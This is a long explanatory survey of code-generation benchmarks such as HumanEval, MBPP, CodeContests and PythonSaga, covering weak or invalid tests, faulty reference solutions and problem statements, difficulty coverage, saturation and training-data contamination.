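1. For each problem, ChatGPT sees the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and proposes difficult new inputs. About 30 of these become the seeds.
2. A program makes small changes to the seeds according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, drops or repeats an item in a list, or removes part of a string. Each valid result joins the pool and can change again, until there are about 1,000 new inputs.
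3. The model's answer and the reference solution both run on every input. If their outputs differ, the answer is wrong.

The second step can produce inputs that make no sense, such as a negative length. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team wrote conditions that inputs must meet, such as n being greater than 0, and dropped inputs that broke them. Without such conditions, a model could fail a problem because of a case the problem statement never mentioned.

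One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's answer sorted the shared elements and then turned them into a Python set, which does not preserve order. In the usual version of Python, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out of a set in order, so the original tests did not expose the mistake. An EvalPlus test with 6, 8 and 1 exposed it, because 8 comes out first.

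The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. The table converts some of Liu and colleagues' scores into numbers of problems solved out of 164, with one answer each:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Apparent solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6% |
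| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 19% |

The drop in scores is a firmer result than the change in ranking that Liu and colleagues stress. The two open CodeLlama models, WizardCoder and Phind, now beat ChatGPT, but only by two and six problems, and gaps that small could be due to chance in which problems the benchmark contains.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues got almost the same scores with a selection of 16 tests per problem. Selecting tests only to run every branch of the reference solution worked poorly, and GPT-4 scored 86.0%, compared with 76.2% on the full set. When the selected tests were ones that had caught other models' wrong answers, it scored 78.7%. A test can run a line of code without exposing the error in it, so the 99.6% line coverage that *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems, reports for its generated tests doesn't show whether they catch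 wrong solutions.

### Errors in the reference solutions

EvalPlus uses the reference solution to determine the correct output. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote HumanEval's solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow.

One of them checks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, it rejects the date if this condition holds:

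```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition holds for day 31 of any month, and the function rejects December 31. None of HumanEval's own tests used such a date, so the bug didn't lower any model's score. If the team had generated tests from the original solution, a model that handled December 31 correctly would have failed.

MBPP needed more repair. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, the EvalPlus team made MBPP+ by starting from the subset that Google had already edited by hand, removing more badly formed problems to leave 399, correcting some wrong solutions and raising the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5. In April 2024, EvalPlus cut MBPP+ again, to 378 problems, because some of the original tests were wrong, and told users to expect scores to rise by about 4 points. Two months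 later, it improved the reference solutions to three more problems. Anyone comparing two MBPP+ scores has to check that both come from the same version.

The extra tests still matter for recent small models. In 2026, Yin and colleagues tested five open models before applying their own training method. The models scored 5 to 9 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, and 9 to 11 points lower on MBPP+ than on the same 378 problems with MBPP's tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 80.4% with MBPP's tests to 69.1% on MBPP+, so about one in seven of the solutions that passed the original tests was wrong. The bigger drop on these problems is consistent with MBPP having fewer original tests than HumanEval.

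### Wrong answers accepted in contest problems

Having many tests did not protect the scraped collections. When Li and colleagues built CodeContests, they took 50 problems from each of several sets that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each:

| Problem set | Tests per problem | Program was wrong | Program was wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
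| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before repair | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after repair | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are much higher than the 6 to 19% in the EvalPlus table, even for HumanEval. One reason is that the model had 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes the tests, at least one of 100 attempts will do so 63% of the time. Weak tests therefore inflate pass@100 much more than pass@1. The model was also weak, so it produced few correct programs relative to the wrong ones that passed. The 60% figure for APPS doesn't mean that 60% of a current model's solutions would be wrong.

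Li and colleagues added tests by changing existing inputs at random, for example by raising a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. After these changes, almost no wrong programs passed the tests, but slow ones still did.

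The sites' own tests aren't perfect either. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study of 541,552 programs that AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. Extra random tests found at least one wrong program for 43.1% of the problems. The share of wrong programs could still be very small, since there were nearly 600 accepted programs per problem, but "accepted by the site" is a slightly unreliable standard for judging other tests.

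Using too few tests also inflates the scores of more recent models. *OJBench* (2025) scored models with increasing numbers of tests and found that every score fell as tests were added, including those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Right answers rejected

Three years after CodeContests came out, Wang and colleagues checked its generated tests against the rules in the problem statements and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million inputs were valid. In topological sorting, for example, the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. The problem's rules don't allow jobs to depend on each other in a circle, but a random change to the input can create one. There is then no right answer, and correct programs may crash or print nonsense.

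The team then ran 1.72 million old submissions, which already had a verdict from the original site, on 10,166 of the problems. For more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The two causes were invalid inputs and problems with several right answers. For example, ten jobs that don't depend on each other have 3,628,800 valid orders, but CodeContests accepts only the stored one.

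CodeContests can have this flaw despite a false-pass rate of only 4%, because tests that reject every program never accept a wrong one. Li and colleagues also looked only at problems that their model had apparently solved, so their sample would not have included a problem that nobody can pass. Most of the broken problems must be in the training set, which holds 98% of CodeContests. Training on them teaches a model that its correct programs are wrong.

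A useful check on a set of tests measures both the share of correct programs that pass and the share of incorrect programs that fail. *AetherCode* (2025) recommends these measures instead of the number of tests, and reports that its own tests correctly sort every program its makers collected. That is a good result, but the tests could still miss a mistake that none of those programs made.

A new hand-written benchmark has no old submissions to measure these shares with, so its makers have to produce their own wrong programs or use ones written by models, as Liu and colleagues did.

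### Repairs since 2025

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests with new ones produced by language-model agents. One agent reads the statement, identifies the limits on the input and the mistakes contestants might make, and writes a program that generates inputs. This avoids the size problem, since a short program can print a network with a million points. A second agent writes a validator program that checks each input against the statement's rules and reports any rule it breaks. The first agent then corrects its generator. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs, and a third agent writes a special checker for problems with more than one right answer.

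The smallest version of CodeContests+ has 25 tests per problem, about a quarter as many as CodeContests. Even so, the number of its problems that met any given standard for accepting right programs and rejecting wrong ones was over 80% higher than in CodeContests. With 98 tests per problem, it was nearly double. The validator can still miss a rule in the statement, and the team has no automatic way to catch that. People miss rules too; for example, a test in the 2007 ICPC World Finals turned out to be invalid.

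In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) targeted the wrong programs that still passed the tests. They found about 6,000 cases where the CodeContests+ tests disagreed with the original verdict. Their agent reads each wrong program and looks for an input that makes that program fail, as Codeforces users do when they attack each other's solutions. For example, some programs compare long texts by turning each into a single number, called a hash. The agent can construct two different texts with the same hash, which random testing would almost never find.

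An attack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the standard solution handles it, and the target program fails. Before the attacks begin, the agent tries to fool the validator and the checker so it can correct them. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems. They later inspected 600 of the new tests and found them all valid.

### Faulty statements

Better tests can't fix a problem whose statement is wrong or unclear. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, read 3,566 problem statements sampled from nine Python or Java benchmarks. Two of the researchers independently noted faults without starting from a fixed list, and a third settled their disagreements. This took about 650 hours. They found ten kinds of fault, and 82% of the statements had at least one.

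That headline is more alarming than the details. The most common fault, in 1,835 statements, was a badly formatted docstring. Next came 1,321 function names that did not match the task, but about 95% of these came from just two sources, which give every function a generic name such as `problem`. Faults that could mislead a programmer were much rarer:

| Fault | Statements | Share of 3,566 |
|---|---|---|
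| Spelling or grammar | 303 | 8.5% |
| Incomplete sentence | 132 | 3.7% |
| Unclear description | 124 | 3.5% |
| Wrong worked example | 15 | 0.4% |

Some of the examples reported as wrong are debatable. Siddiq and colleagues say the example in one HumanEval problem should show Python's value `None` instead of a blank line. But an interactive Python session prints nothing when a function returns `None`, so a user would see the blank line.

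The study also suggests that Google's hand editing of MBPP made its problem statements clearer. Siddiq and colleagues sampled 261 problems from the edited subset and marked none as unclear. They marked 6.3% of the statements they sampled from a multilingual benchmark with nearly all the original MBPP problems as unclear.

They then corrected the HumanEval statements and ran five models on the old and new versions. GPT-3.5's pass@1 rose from 24.9% to 27.5% in Python and fell from 87.6% to 71.3% in Java. I wouldn't conclude much from either result. Liu and colleagues measured ChatGPT at around 70% on the same Python problems, so something in the Python set-up was probably rejecting correct answers. When the researchers renamed badly named functions, every model scored zero on those problems in both languages, most likely because the tests still called the functions by their old names.

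### How often benchmark makers check their work

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 672 code benchmarks published from 2014 to 2025 and argue that benchmark makers should be more rigorous. They found no quality checks in 46% of the benchmarks. Another 45.8% were checked manually, and only 1.2% by running the code.

They also report that 82.5% ignored code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. This figure presumably covers only benchmarks that come with tests, since the yearly counts (24 in 2023, 77 in 2024 and 123 in 2025) add up to far less than 82.5% of 672. Tests with good coverage could still be weak, since branch coverage alone did little for HumanEval+, but tests that never run part of the reference solution are certainly incomplete.

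The reviewers counted a check as missing if the paper didn't mention it, so some careful teams may appear careless. But a quick look at a random sample was enough to count as a manual check. The number of benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. The reviewers also surveyed 49 researchers, about half of whom had built a code benchmark. All of them agreed that a checklist would improve quality, and some said they had skipped steps they knew mattered because they lacked time.

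## Difficulty range and coverage of introductory programming

A benchmark measures only the skills its problems require, even if its tests are perfect. If nearly all the problems are easy, the better models all score high and are hard to tell apart. If the problems cover only a few topics, a high score is no evidence of skill in others. In 2024, three researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar checked HumanEval and MBPP for both faults.

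### The PythonSaga audit

Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, began with a list of 38 programming concepts, which they compiled from GeeksforGeeks, LeetCode and another practice site, HackerEarth. They sorted the concepts into three levels. The last two columns show how much of each benchmark fell into each level:

| Level | Concepts | Examples | HumanEval | MBPP sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
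| Basic | 11 | Variables, control flow, functions, input and output, files | about 78% | about 78% |
| Intermediate | 12 | Sorting, recursion, stacks, linked lists, classes | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Advanced | 15 | Trees, graphs, backtracking, dynamic programming | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Five computer science postgraduates, all with at least three years' experience of Python and competitive programming, labeled the problems. They worked unpaid, without internet access or a time limit. Each read all 164 HumanEval problems and a random 164 from MBPP, chose the one concept they thought most important for solving each problem, and rated the problem easy, medium or hard.

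Five concepts accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of the MBPP sample, averaged over the annotators: mathematics, control flow and conditions, basic data structures, variables and data types, and Python's built-in functions. Fourteen concepts didn't appear, including classes and objects, linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking (a search that undoes a choice when it leads nowhere). Yadav and colleagues give 14 as 37.8% of the concepts, which is right for a total of 37, but their printed list has 38, so they seem to have left one out of the count.

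A majority vote determined each problem's difficulty. In HumanEval, 84.8% of the problems were rated easy, 14.6% medium and one problem hard. In the MBPP sample, 89.6% were rated easy, 10.4% medium and none hard.

In another audit, Dai and colleagues found a similar concentration in MBPP, classifying 77% of its problems as mathematics or lists. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* describes MBPP as covering a broader range of programming concepts than HumanEval, but the annotators' labels give little support for that.

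### What one label per problem hides

Labeling each problem with only one concept makes counting simple, but it leaves out most of the concepts a program uses. The exercise that adds 1 to every number in a list needs a function, a list, arithmetic and a way to repeat a step, but it is counted under only one concept. All 164 HumanEval problems require a function, whatever label the annotators chose. A concept that no annotator thought most important is missing from the audit, but it may still appear in many solutions. Austin and colleagues avoided the one-concept limit by allowing several tags per problem when they sorted MBPP.

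The difficulty label also depends on which solution the annotator has in mind. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A programmer can find the tenth number with a loop, a function that calls itself (recursion) or a table of stored intermediate results (dynamic programming). Yadav and colleagues classify these as basic, intermediate and advanced, respectively. They encouraged their annotators to use brute force where it worked and not to worry about optimized solutions, which probably shifted some labels towards basic.

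Looser labeling would therefore raise the shares of concepts like recursion and sorting, but it would barely raise the share of classes, because each answer in HumanEval or MBPP is a single function.

The difficulty votes are good evidence that experienced programmers find most MBPP and HumanEval problems easy, but poor evidence about which ones are harder. Yadav and colleagues report significant consensus on MBPP, where all five annotators agreed on 40.2% of the problems and four out of five agreed on another 42.1%. But five people who each voted "easy" five times out of six without reading the problems would all agree on about 40% of them and fall one vote short on about another 40%. The real votes did contain some information, because a majority chose "medium" on 10.4% of the problems, compared with about 3.5% under random voting. On HumanEval, at least two annotators disagreed with the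 most common rating on nearly a third of the problems.

### Coverage of a first course

A benchmark can cover little of programming as a whole and still cover much of a first course. For example, *Automatic generation of introductory programming exercises with large language models* (Ta, Nguyen and Gottipati, 2026) describes a first-year course at Singapore Management University that leaves out trees and dynamic programming. A benchmark of introductory programming does not need to include them.

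The audit's figures show a gap at the basic level, although Yadav and colleagues don't remark on it. All five dominant concepts are basic ones. Subtracting their share from the total for the basic level leaves about 6% of HumanEval (some ten problems) and less than 1% of the MBPP sample (about one problem) for the other six basic concepts, which include file handling, error handling, and input and output. Both benchmarks mostly test short calculations and operations on lists and strings, and cover little else from a first course.

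How much that matters depends on the course. *What Do "CS1" and "CS2" Mean?*, a survey about first and second programming courses (CS1 and CS2), found some agreement on the most basic topics and little beyond them. The University of Maryland's *High-Level Learning Outcomes* for a course in a language such as Java include writing classes and mastering basic exception handling, which means dealing with errors that would otherwise stop a program. The missing classes are a serious omission for that course but may not matter at all for one that uses only plain functions in Python.

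### PythonSaga's own problems

Yadav and colleagues went back to GeeksforGeeks and LeetCode to build a replacement. For each concept, they picked one problem that the sites had labeled easy, two labeled medium and two labeled hard, for a total of 185. They then rewrote every problem statement by hand, without AI tools, changing the story but keeping the solution.

One of the original problems is to find the length of the longest substring with no repeated characters. The new version describes a row of cars at a show, and the task is to find the length of the longest stretch in which no two cars are the same brand. For Audi, Ford, Audi, Fiat, the answer is 3, as it is for the string "abac". The same method solves both problems. The program goes along the row, records the last position of each brand, and moves the start of the current stretch past the earlier car whenever a brand repeats within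 it. A model now has to recognize the familiar string problem from a description of cars.

The scores were very low. The team drew 20 answers per problem from each of 16 models, four of which appear here:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Code Llama Python, 13 billion parameters | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | 0.2% | 2.2% |

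Yadav and colleagues take these results as a sign that the benchmark is robust, but flaws in the problems may also explain some of the low scores. GPT-4's score of 12.4% is lower than the share of problems that the sites call easy. Even with 20 attempts, no model solved any of the problems on basic data structures, though HumanEval has many such problems and GPT-4 did well on them. GPT-4 also solved a larger share of the intermediate problems (46.6%) than of the basic ones (42.3%).

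The problems' format may have caused the drop in scores. The car-show statement requires the solver to take the brands from the user and print the answer. But PythonSaga's problems, like HumanEval's, are solved by writing functions. In the one problem that the paper prints in full, the function receives a number of toys as its argument, the docstring includes an instruction to take that number from the user, and the tests compare the value the function returns. Code that follows the docstring literally will wait for typed input and fail. The paper has no scores for the same problems in their original wording, so readers can't tell from it how much of the drop comes from harder puzzles, new stories or contradictory instructions.

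### Whose difficulty?

Words like "easy" and "hard" can rest on quite different judgments:

| Basis | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author's intent | MHPP's rules for its seven problem types | The author may misjudge |
| Annotators' votes | The PythonSaga audit | Experts rate for experts |
| Site labels | The APPS tiers | Each site has its own audience |
| People's success rates or ratings | Codeforces ratings | They describe only people who tried |
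| Models' pass rates | The filter behind LBPP | They change with the models and the wording |

LeetCode's audience includes many people preparing for job interviews. Ta and colleagues, whose students start with no programming experience, report that many of its easy problems are quite challenging for novices. They use a scale of their own, and one of its "easy" exercises asks whether every age in a list is above a given number. Most students manage this once they have learned about loops, but a few put a `return` line in the wrong place, as in this example:

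```python
def all_older(ages, limit):
    for a in ages:
        if a <= limit:
            return False
        return True
```

The last line should come after the loop. Here it ends the function as soon as the first age passes, so a list of 24, 36, 45 and 21 with a limit of 23 gives `True`.

An "intermediate" exercise in the same course asks for the strings that appear in only one of two lists. Novices often check the first list against the second but forget to do the reverse. A "hard" exercise is the Caesar cipher, which most novices struggle with. The top models that Sharma and Chopra tested solved the cipher in Python, along with everything else in the set, so models can reliably solve all of a first course's exercises, from easy to hard, in at least some cases.

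Site labels have been a better guide to difficulty for models. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports these pass@1 scores on LeetCode problems in Python:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.3% | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 88.7% | 80.0% |

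The easy problems in *PerfArena* (2026) do not separate the models it tests, and the hard ones no longer separate the best models, though they still separate smaller models from the best. The benchmark uses 33 LeetCode problems at each difficulty level in seven programming languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 100% of the easy and medium problems and 99% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.4 mini passed 99% of the easy problems and 73% of the hard ones. The gap was wider on number theory, where Astra passed 90% and GPT-5.4 mini 24%, but the set has only three such problems.

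Success rates measure difficulty by people's results instead of the site's judgment. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) reports that LeetCode's acceptance rates for people's answers to 2,707 problems average 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. These rates depend on who attempts each problem, so a hard problem that attracts strong users may have a higher rate than an easy one that attracts beginners. Contest ratings correct for this by taking each competitor's strength into account.

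Fine-grained difficulty ratings can also show where a model starts to fail. *Evaluating the Limitations of Local LLMs in Solving Complex Programming Challenges* (2025) describes an earlier test of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 1,981 problems from Kattis, which rates problems from 1 to 10. The success rate was 68% on problems rated 1 to 2, 21% on those rated 2 to 4, and practically zero above that. The breakdown by rating is doubtful, because the two lower bands include only 113 solved problems, while each model solved over 200 in total.

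GPT-4o did poorly in the one careful trial of using a language model to label problem difficulty, which could save benchmark makers labor. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) had it rate 1,825 LeetCode problems, and it often rated hard ones as easy. A much simpler statistical model that used input limits and people's acceptance rates did far better. GPT-4o also labeled as medium nearly all of the new problems it had written to be hard.

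### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

The simplest way to measure how difficult a problem is for models is to see which ones solve it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) runs three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 once on each problem. A problem is easy if all three solve it, medium if the smallest fails but a larger one succeeds, hard if only the largest succeeds, and very hard if none do. A single run per model is limited evidence of a problem's difficulty.

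Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024), in *TaskEval*, used a more careful method, item response theory. It comes from psychological testing and estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Their test-takers were GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. For every problem in HumanEval+, GPT-4 wrote 18 versions of the statement, with three levels of detail and six wordings of each, and left out the worked examples. Each model answered every version five times, which made 90 answers per problem. Its score on the problem was the share that passed all the tests. The team then fitted this formula to the scores:

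expected score = 1 / (1 + [δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − θ)/θ]^a)

θ is the model's ability and δ is the problem's difficulty, both between 0 and 1. The exponent a is the problem's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 0.5. On a problem with difficulty 0.3 and discrimination 0.5, a model with ability 0.7 should score 0.70, or 0.97 if the discrimination were 2.

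The problems that separated the models best mostly had a difficulty between 0.2 and 0.4. All the models did about equally well on the easiest ones and about equally badly on the hardest.

Tambon and colleagues also asked paid developers to judge the problems. In a pilot, several participants had used language models to write code although the rules forbade it, so the main study asked for estimates of the time needed instead of solutions. The developers' ratings often disagreed with the models' results, and two examples show how much depends on wording:

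- One HumanEval problem asks whether a list is in ascending order, and wants the answer `False` if any number has more than one duplicate. All five models failed with the original text. A version that said "appears more than twice" helped, and across the 18 versions the difficulty came out at only 0.17. The developers gave the problem 4 out of 6.
- A problem from ClassEval, a hand-written set of 100 Python classes, asks for a method that writes a database query. All five models solved it with the original text, in which a worked example shows almost the whole query. Without the example, the difficulty was 0.75. The developers gave it 3 out of 6.

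When a benchmark words each problem only one way, its scores reflect both how hard the wording is to understand and how hard the task is. Testing reworded versions of each problem partly separates the two, but requires running many more answers.

When *a* is negative, weaker models do better on a problem than stronger ones, which can indicate that the problem is faulty. The team examined 12 such problems of low difficulty, nine from ClassEval and three from HumanEval+, and found faults in the statements of eight. One problem that seemed sound asks for a function that keeps only the integers in a list. Python treats `True` as a kind of integer, so the check that GPT-3.5 usually wrote would keep `True` as well. Code Llama, the weakest model overall, checked for the exact type and did better.

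### CodeEval's three levels

Brahman and Mahoor wrote all 602 problems in CodeEval themselves, gave each a level according to the Python concepts it requires, and used models to check the levels. The 24 categories have 20 to 48 problems each, and 228 of the problems ask for a class instead of a function. The categories draw on *Fluent Python*, a book for people who already program in Python, so they range from sorting and basic data types to concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time. A first course would not always set the problems that CodeEval labels "beginner".

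The table gives the scores of five of the 15 models. CodeEval awards partial credit (a program that passes seven of ten tests gets 0.7), so these scores are not comparable with pass@1.

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.4% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 82.8% |
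| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.1% | 83.1% | 69.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 89.9% | 77.5% | 58.9% | 74.0% |

The paper lists 203 intermediate and 264 advanced problems, but the overall scores work out only with those two numbers swapped.

The beginner problems barely separate models released two years apart. GPT-4.1 (2025) beat GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) by 4.7 points on them, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 if we treat the two scores as independent. On the advanced problems, the gap was 12.9 points (interval about 5 to 21). Eleven of the 15 models scored between 91.3% and 94.4% on the beginner level, and the best of them, Llama 4 Scout, ranked only tenth overall. When models of such different strength score about the same, some of the remaining failures may come from the problems or their tests.

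Brahman and Mahoor tested whether scores fall from one level to the next. The drop from intermediate to advanced was large and statistically significant. The drop from beginner to intermediate was small and just short of significance (p = 0.067), and four models, including GPT-4.1, scored higher on the intermediate problems. The distinction between beginner and intermediate does little to separate these models, though it may still be useful to a teacher.

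### How HumanEval filled up

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. HumanEval took about four years to reach that point. The Codex figure below is from Chen and colleagues, and the others are from OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public set of evaluation code and results that OpenAI stopped updating for new models in July 2025.

| Model | Released | HumanEval score |
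|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2021 | 28.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | November 2023 | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 94.5% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | April 2025 | 88.4% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | April 2025 | 99.3% |

At 99.3%, o4-mini fails about one of the 164 problems, so a better model has almost nothing left to gain. The number of problems also limits which differences between models can be statistically significant. If two equally good models differ on five problems, the same model solves all five by chance 6.25% of the time. With six problems, this falls to 3.1%. At the usual 5% threshold, a model therefore has to win at least six problems, even if it loses none. Once a model fails only five problems, a score of 97.0%, even a perfect model can't beat it by a statistically significant margin. In this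 table, o4-mini is past that point, and so is o3-mini at high effort, with 97.6%.

Rankings near the top can also be misleading. In the table, o3 solved about 18 fewer problems than o4-mini and also scored below GPT-4.1, although it beat both on the graduate-level science questions reported on the same page. OpenAI doesn't explain the low score, which could reflect how o3 presented its answers rather than trouble with the exercises.

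MBPP has become uninformative even though no model scores close to 100%. *MultiPL-E* (2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages and found MBPP easier in 51 of 57 combinations of model and language. Codex scored 60.3% on MBPP in Python. In the *Haiku to Opus* comparison, the smallest Claude 4.5 model also scored 60.3% on MBPP, and the largest scored 75.9%. The matching scores are a coincidence, because the two groups used different prompts and different subsets of the problems. But it is hard to believe that a strong model from late 2025 can't write a quarter of these five-line functions. The failures are more likely due to faulty problems, which a better model can't fix.

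Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models people want to compare. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the versions with extra tests. Scores ranged from 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+. These problems are still hard enough to be useful to people who train small models.

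### What a first course assesses and most benchmarks leave out

Harder puzzles would fix saturation, but they wouldn't fill the gaps in introductory coverage. The University of Maryland expects students to read code as well as write it, to define key terms, to use programming tools and to document their solutions. HumanEval and MBPP assess only writing. Some of the missing skills would be easy to add, and different sources suit different skills:

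| Skill | How a course might assess it | Where a benchmark could get problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and tracing code | Ask what a program prints | Course quizzes, or existing reference solutions |
| Debugging | Hand out a faulty program to repair | Students' programs, or rejected contest submissions |
| Input and output | Ask the user for text and print a reply | Course exercises and practice sites |
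| Files | Set a project that reads and writes data | Course projects, or new hand-written problems |

Tracing questions take almost no work to make from an existing benchmark. A script can give the model the one-line solution to the add-1 exercise, prompt it for the return value on the list [4, 0], and run the code to get the correct answer, [5, 1]. It can repeat this for every reference solution with any number of inputs. Course quizzes add questions that such a script wouldn't produce, such as why a program fails to compile.

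Contest sites have plenty of material for debugging, and CodeContests already includes rejected programs. But contestants' mistakes tend to concern speed and rare special cases. The natural place to find beginners' mistakes, such as a misplaced `return True`, is in beginners' work, as when Zhang and colleagues used real programs from second-year students. Without student work, experienced teachers can write such bugs by hand because they know, as Ta and colleagues do, which ones to expect in each exercise.

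MBPP leaves out input and output because Google told its crowdworkers not to write code that prints. Contest problems require a program to read and print text, but not to hold a short exchange with a user, as the greeting exercise in CSEPrompts does. To test such an exchange reliably, a benchmark maker has to supply the user's replies as input and allow for the program's questions in the output.

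Testing problems that use files takes a little more set-up, because a file has to exist on disk before the program runs. In CodeEval, each test can include set-up code that runs before the check. In one printed example, this code gives a function an empty list and catches the resulting error, and the check confirms that the error occurred. Set-up code could also create a small file for a function to read. CodeEval has 20 problems on file formats and 20 on error handling. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% on the file problems and 84.2% on error handling, with a margin of 11 points on the latter.

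Documentation and style are the hardest to add, since a unit test can't judge whether a comment is helpful. A course's marking scheme can supply the criteria, as in the Miami food pantry lab, but a person then has to read every answer.

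## Whether models have already seen the problems

A high score is weak evidence of programming skill if the model has trained on the answers. This happens in two ways, and only one depends on how the benchmark's makers got their problems.

Collected problems are public before any benchmark uses them. LeetCode users post solutions on the site, and copies appear in blog posts and GitHub repositories, so a model that trains on those pages trains on the benchmark's answers. Many of MBPP's hand-written problems also match pages on GeeksforGeeks.

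The other kind of leakage affects any published benchmark, hand-written or not. Researchers copy the benchmark file into their own projects, and the copies end up in later training data. Matton and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for HumanEval's prompts and found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

Outsiders who test a commercial model on a benchmark can also leak the problems, because the model's maker receives them and may later train on a sample of users' requests. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts with so much cut out that the task was unclear, and it still produced the exact reference solution.

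### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the benchmark, which is possible only if the data are public. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched about 100 GB of GitHub code from The Pile and 60 GB of Python from The Stack, both public collections. They looked for the reference solutions, not the problem statements.

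They first compared each solution with every stretch of text of the same length. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other. They then ran Dolos, a plagiarism checker for student programs, on the 500 closest matches. Running it on everything would have been too slow, at an estimated 520,000 processor hours for MBPP and the Python files in The Stack. Dolos compares the structure of the code, so renaming a variable makes no difference. The final score is the higher of the two scores, and a solution counts as seen if it reaches 100.

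| Collection | Year | HumanEval solutions seen | MBPP solutions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |
| The Stack | 2022 | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |

The Pile is older than HumanEval and MBPP, so its matches can't be copies of the benchmarks and must be code that people had already written, mostly short and common programs. The Stack is newer than both benchmarks, so some of its 104 MBPP matches may be copies, even though its makers had tried to remove both by matching text.

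Models did much better on problems whose solutions resembled something in their training data. StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems with the closest matches and 22% of the tenth with the most distant ones. Pythia, trained on The Pile, solved 40% and 8%.

Part of this gap could arise without memorisation, because easy problems have short, common solutions. Riddell and colleagues checked this by comparing models with different training data. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with solutions in The Stack and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL trained on The Pile, where the search found only 2 of those 104 solutions. It solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. The 104 problems therefore don't seem to be easier, and StarCoderBase's advantage on them very probably comes from training on the answers.

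That check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in The Pile are also in The Stack. All the models had seen much the same answers, so if they do better on those problems, it may be because the problems are easier.

Models can also fail problems they have seen. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase got it wrong, although its training data had at least ten similar programs. The code is so short that the model may never have linked it to this description.

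### What each detection method misses

Different ways of comparing texts or programs miss different kinds of matches. The examples for edit distance and Dolos come from Riddell and colleagues' search.

| Method | What it compares | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | Identical runs of characters | Misses a copy with one renamed variable |
| Edit distance | Number of changed characters | Scores 79 for a program with the same structure but different names |
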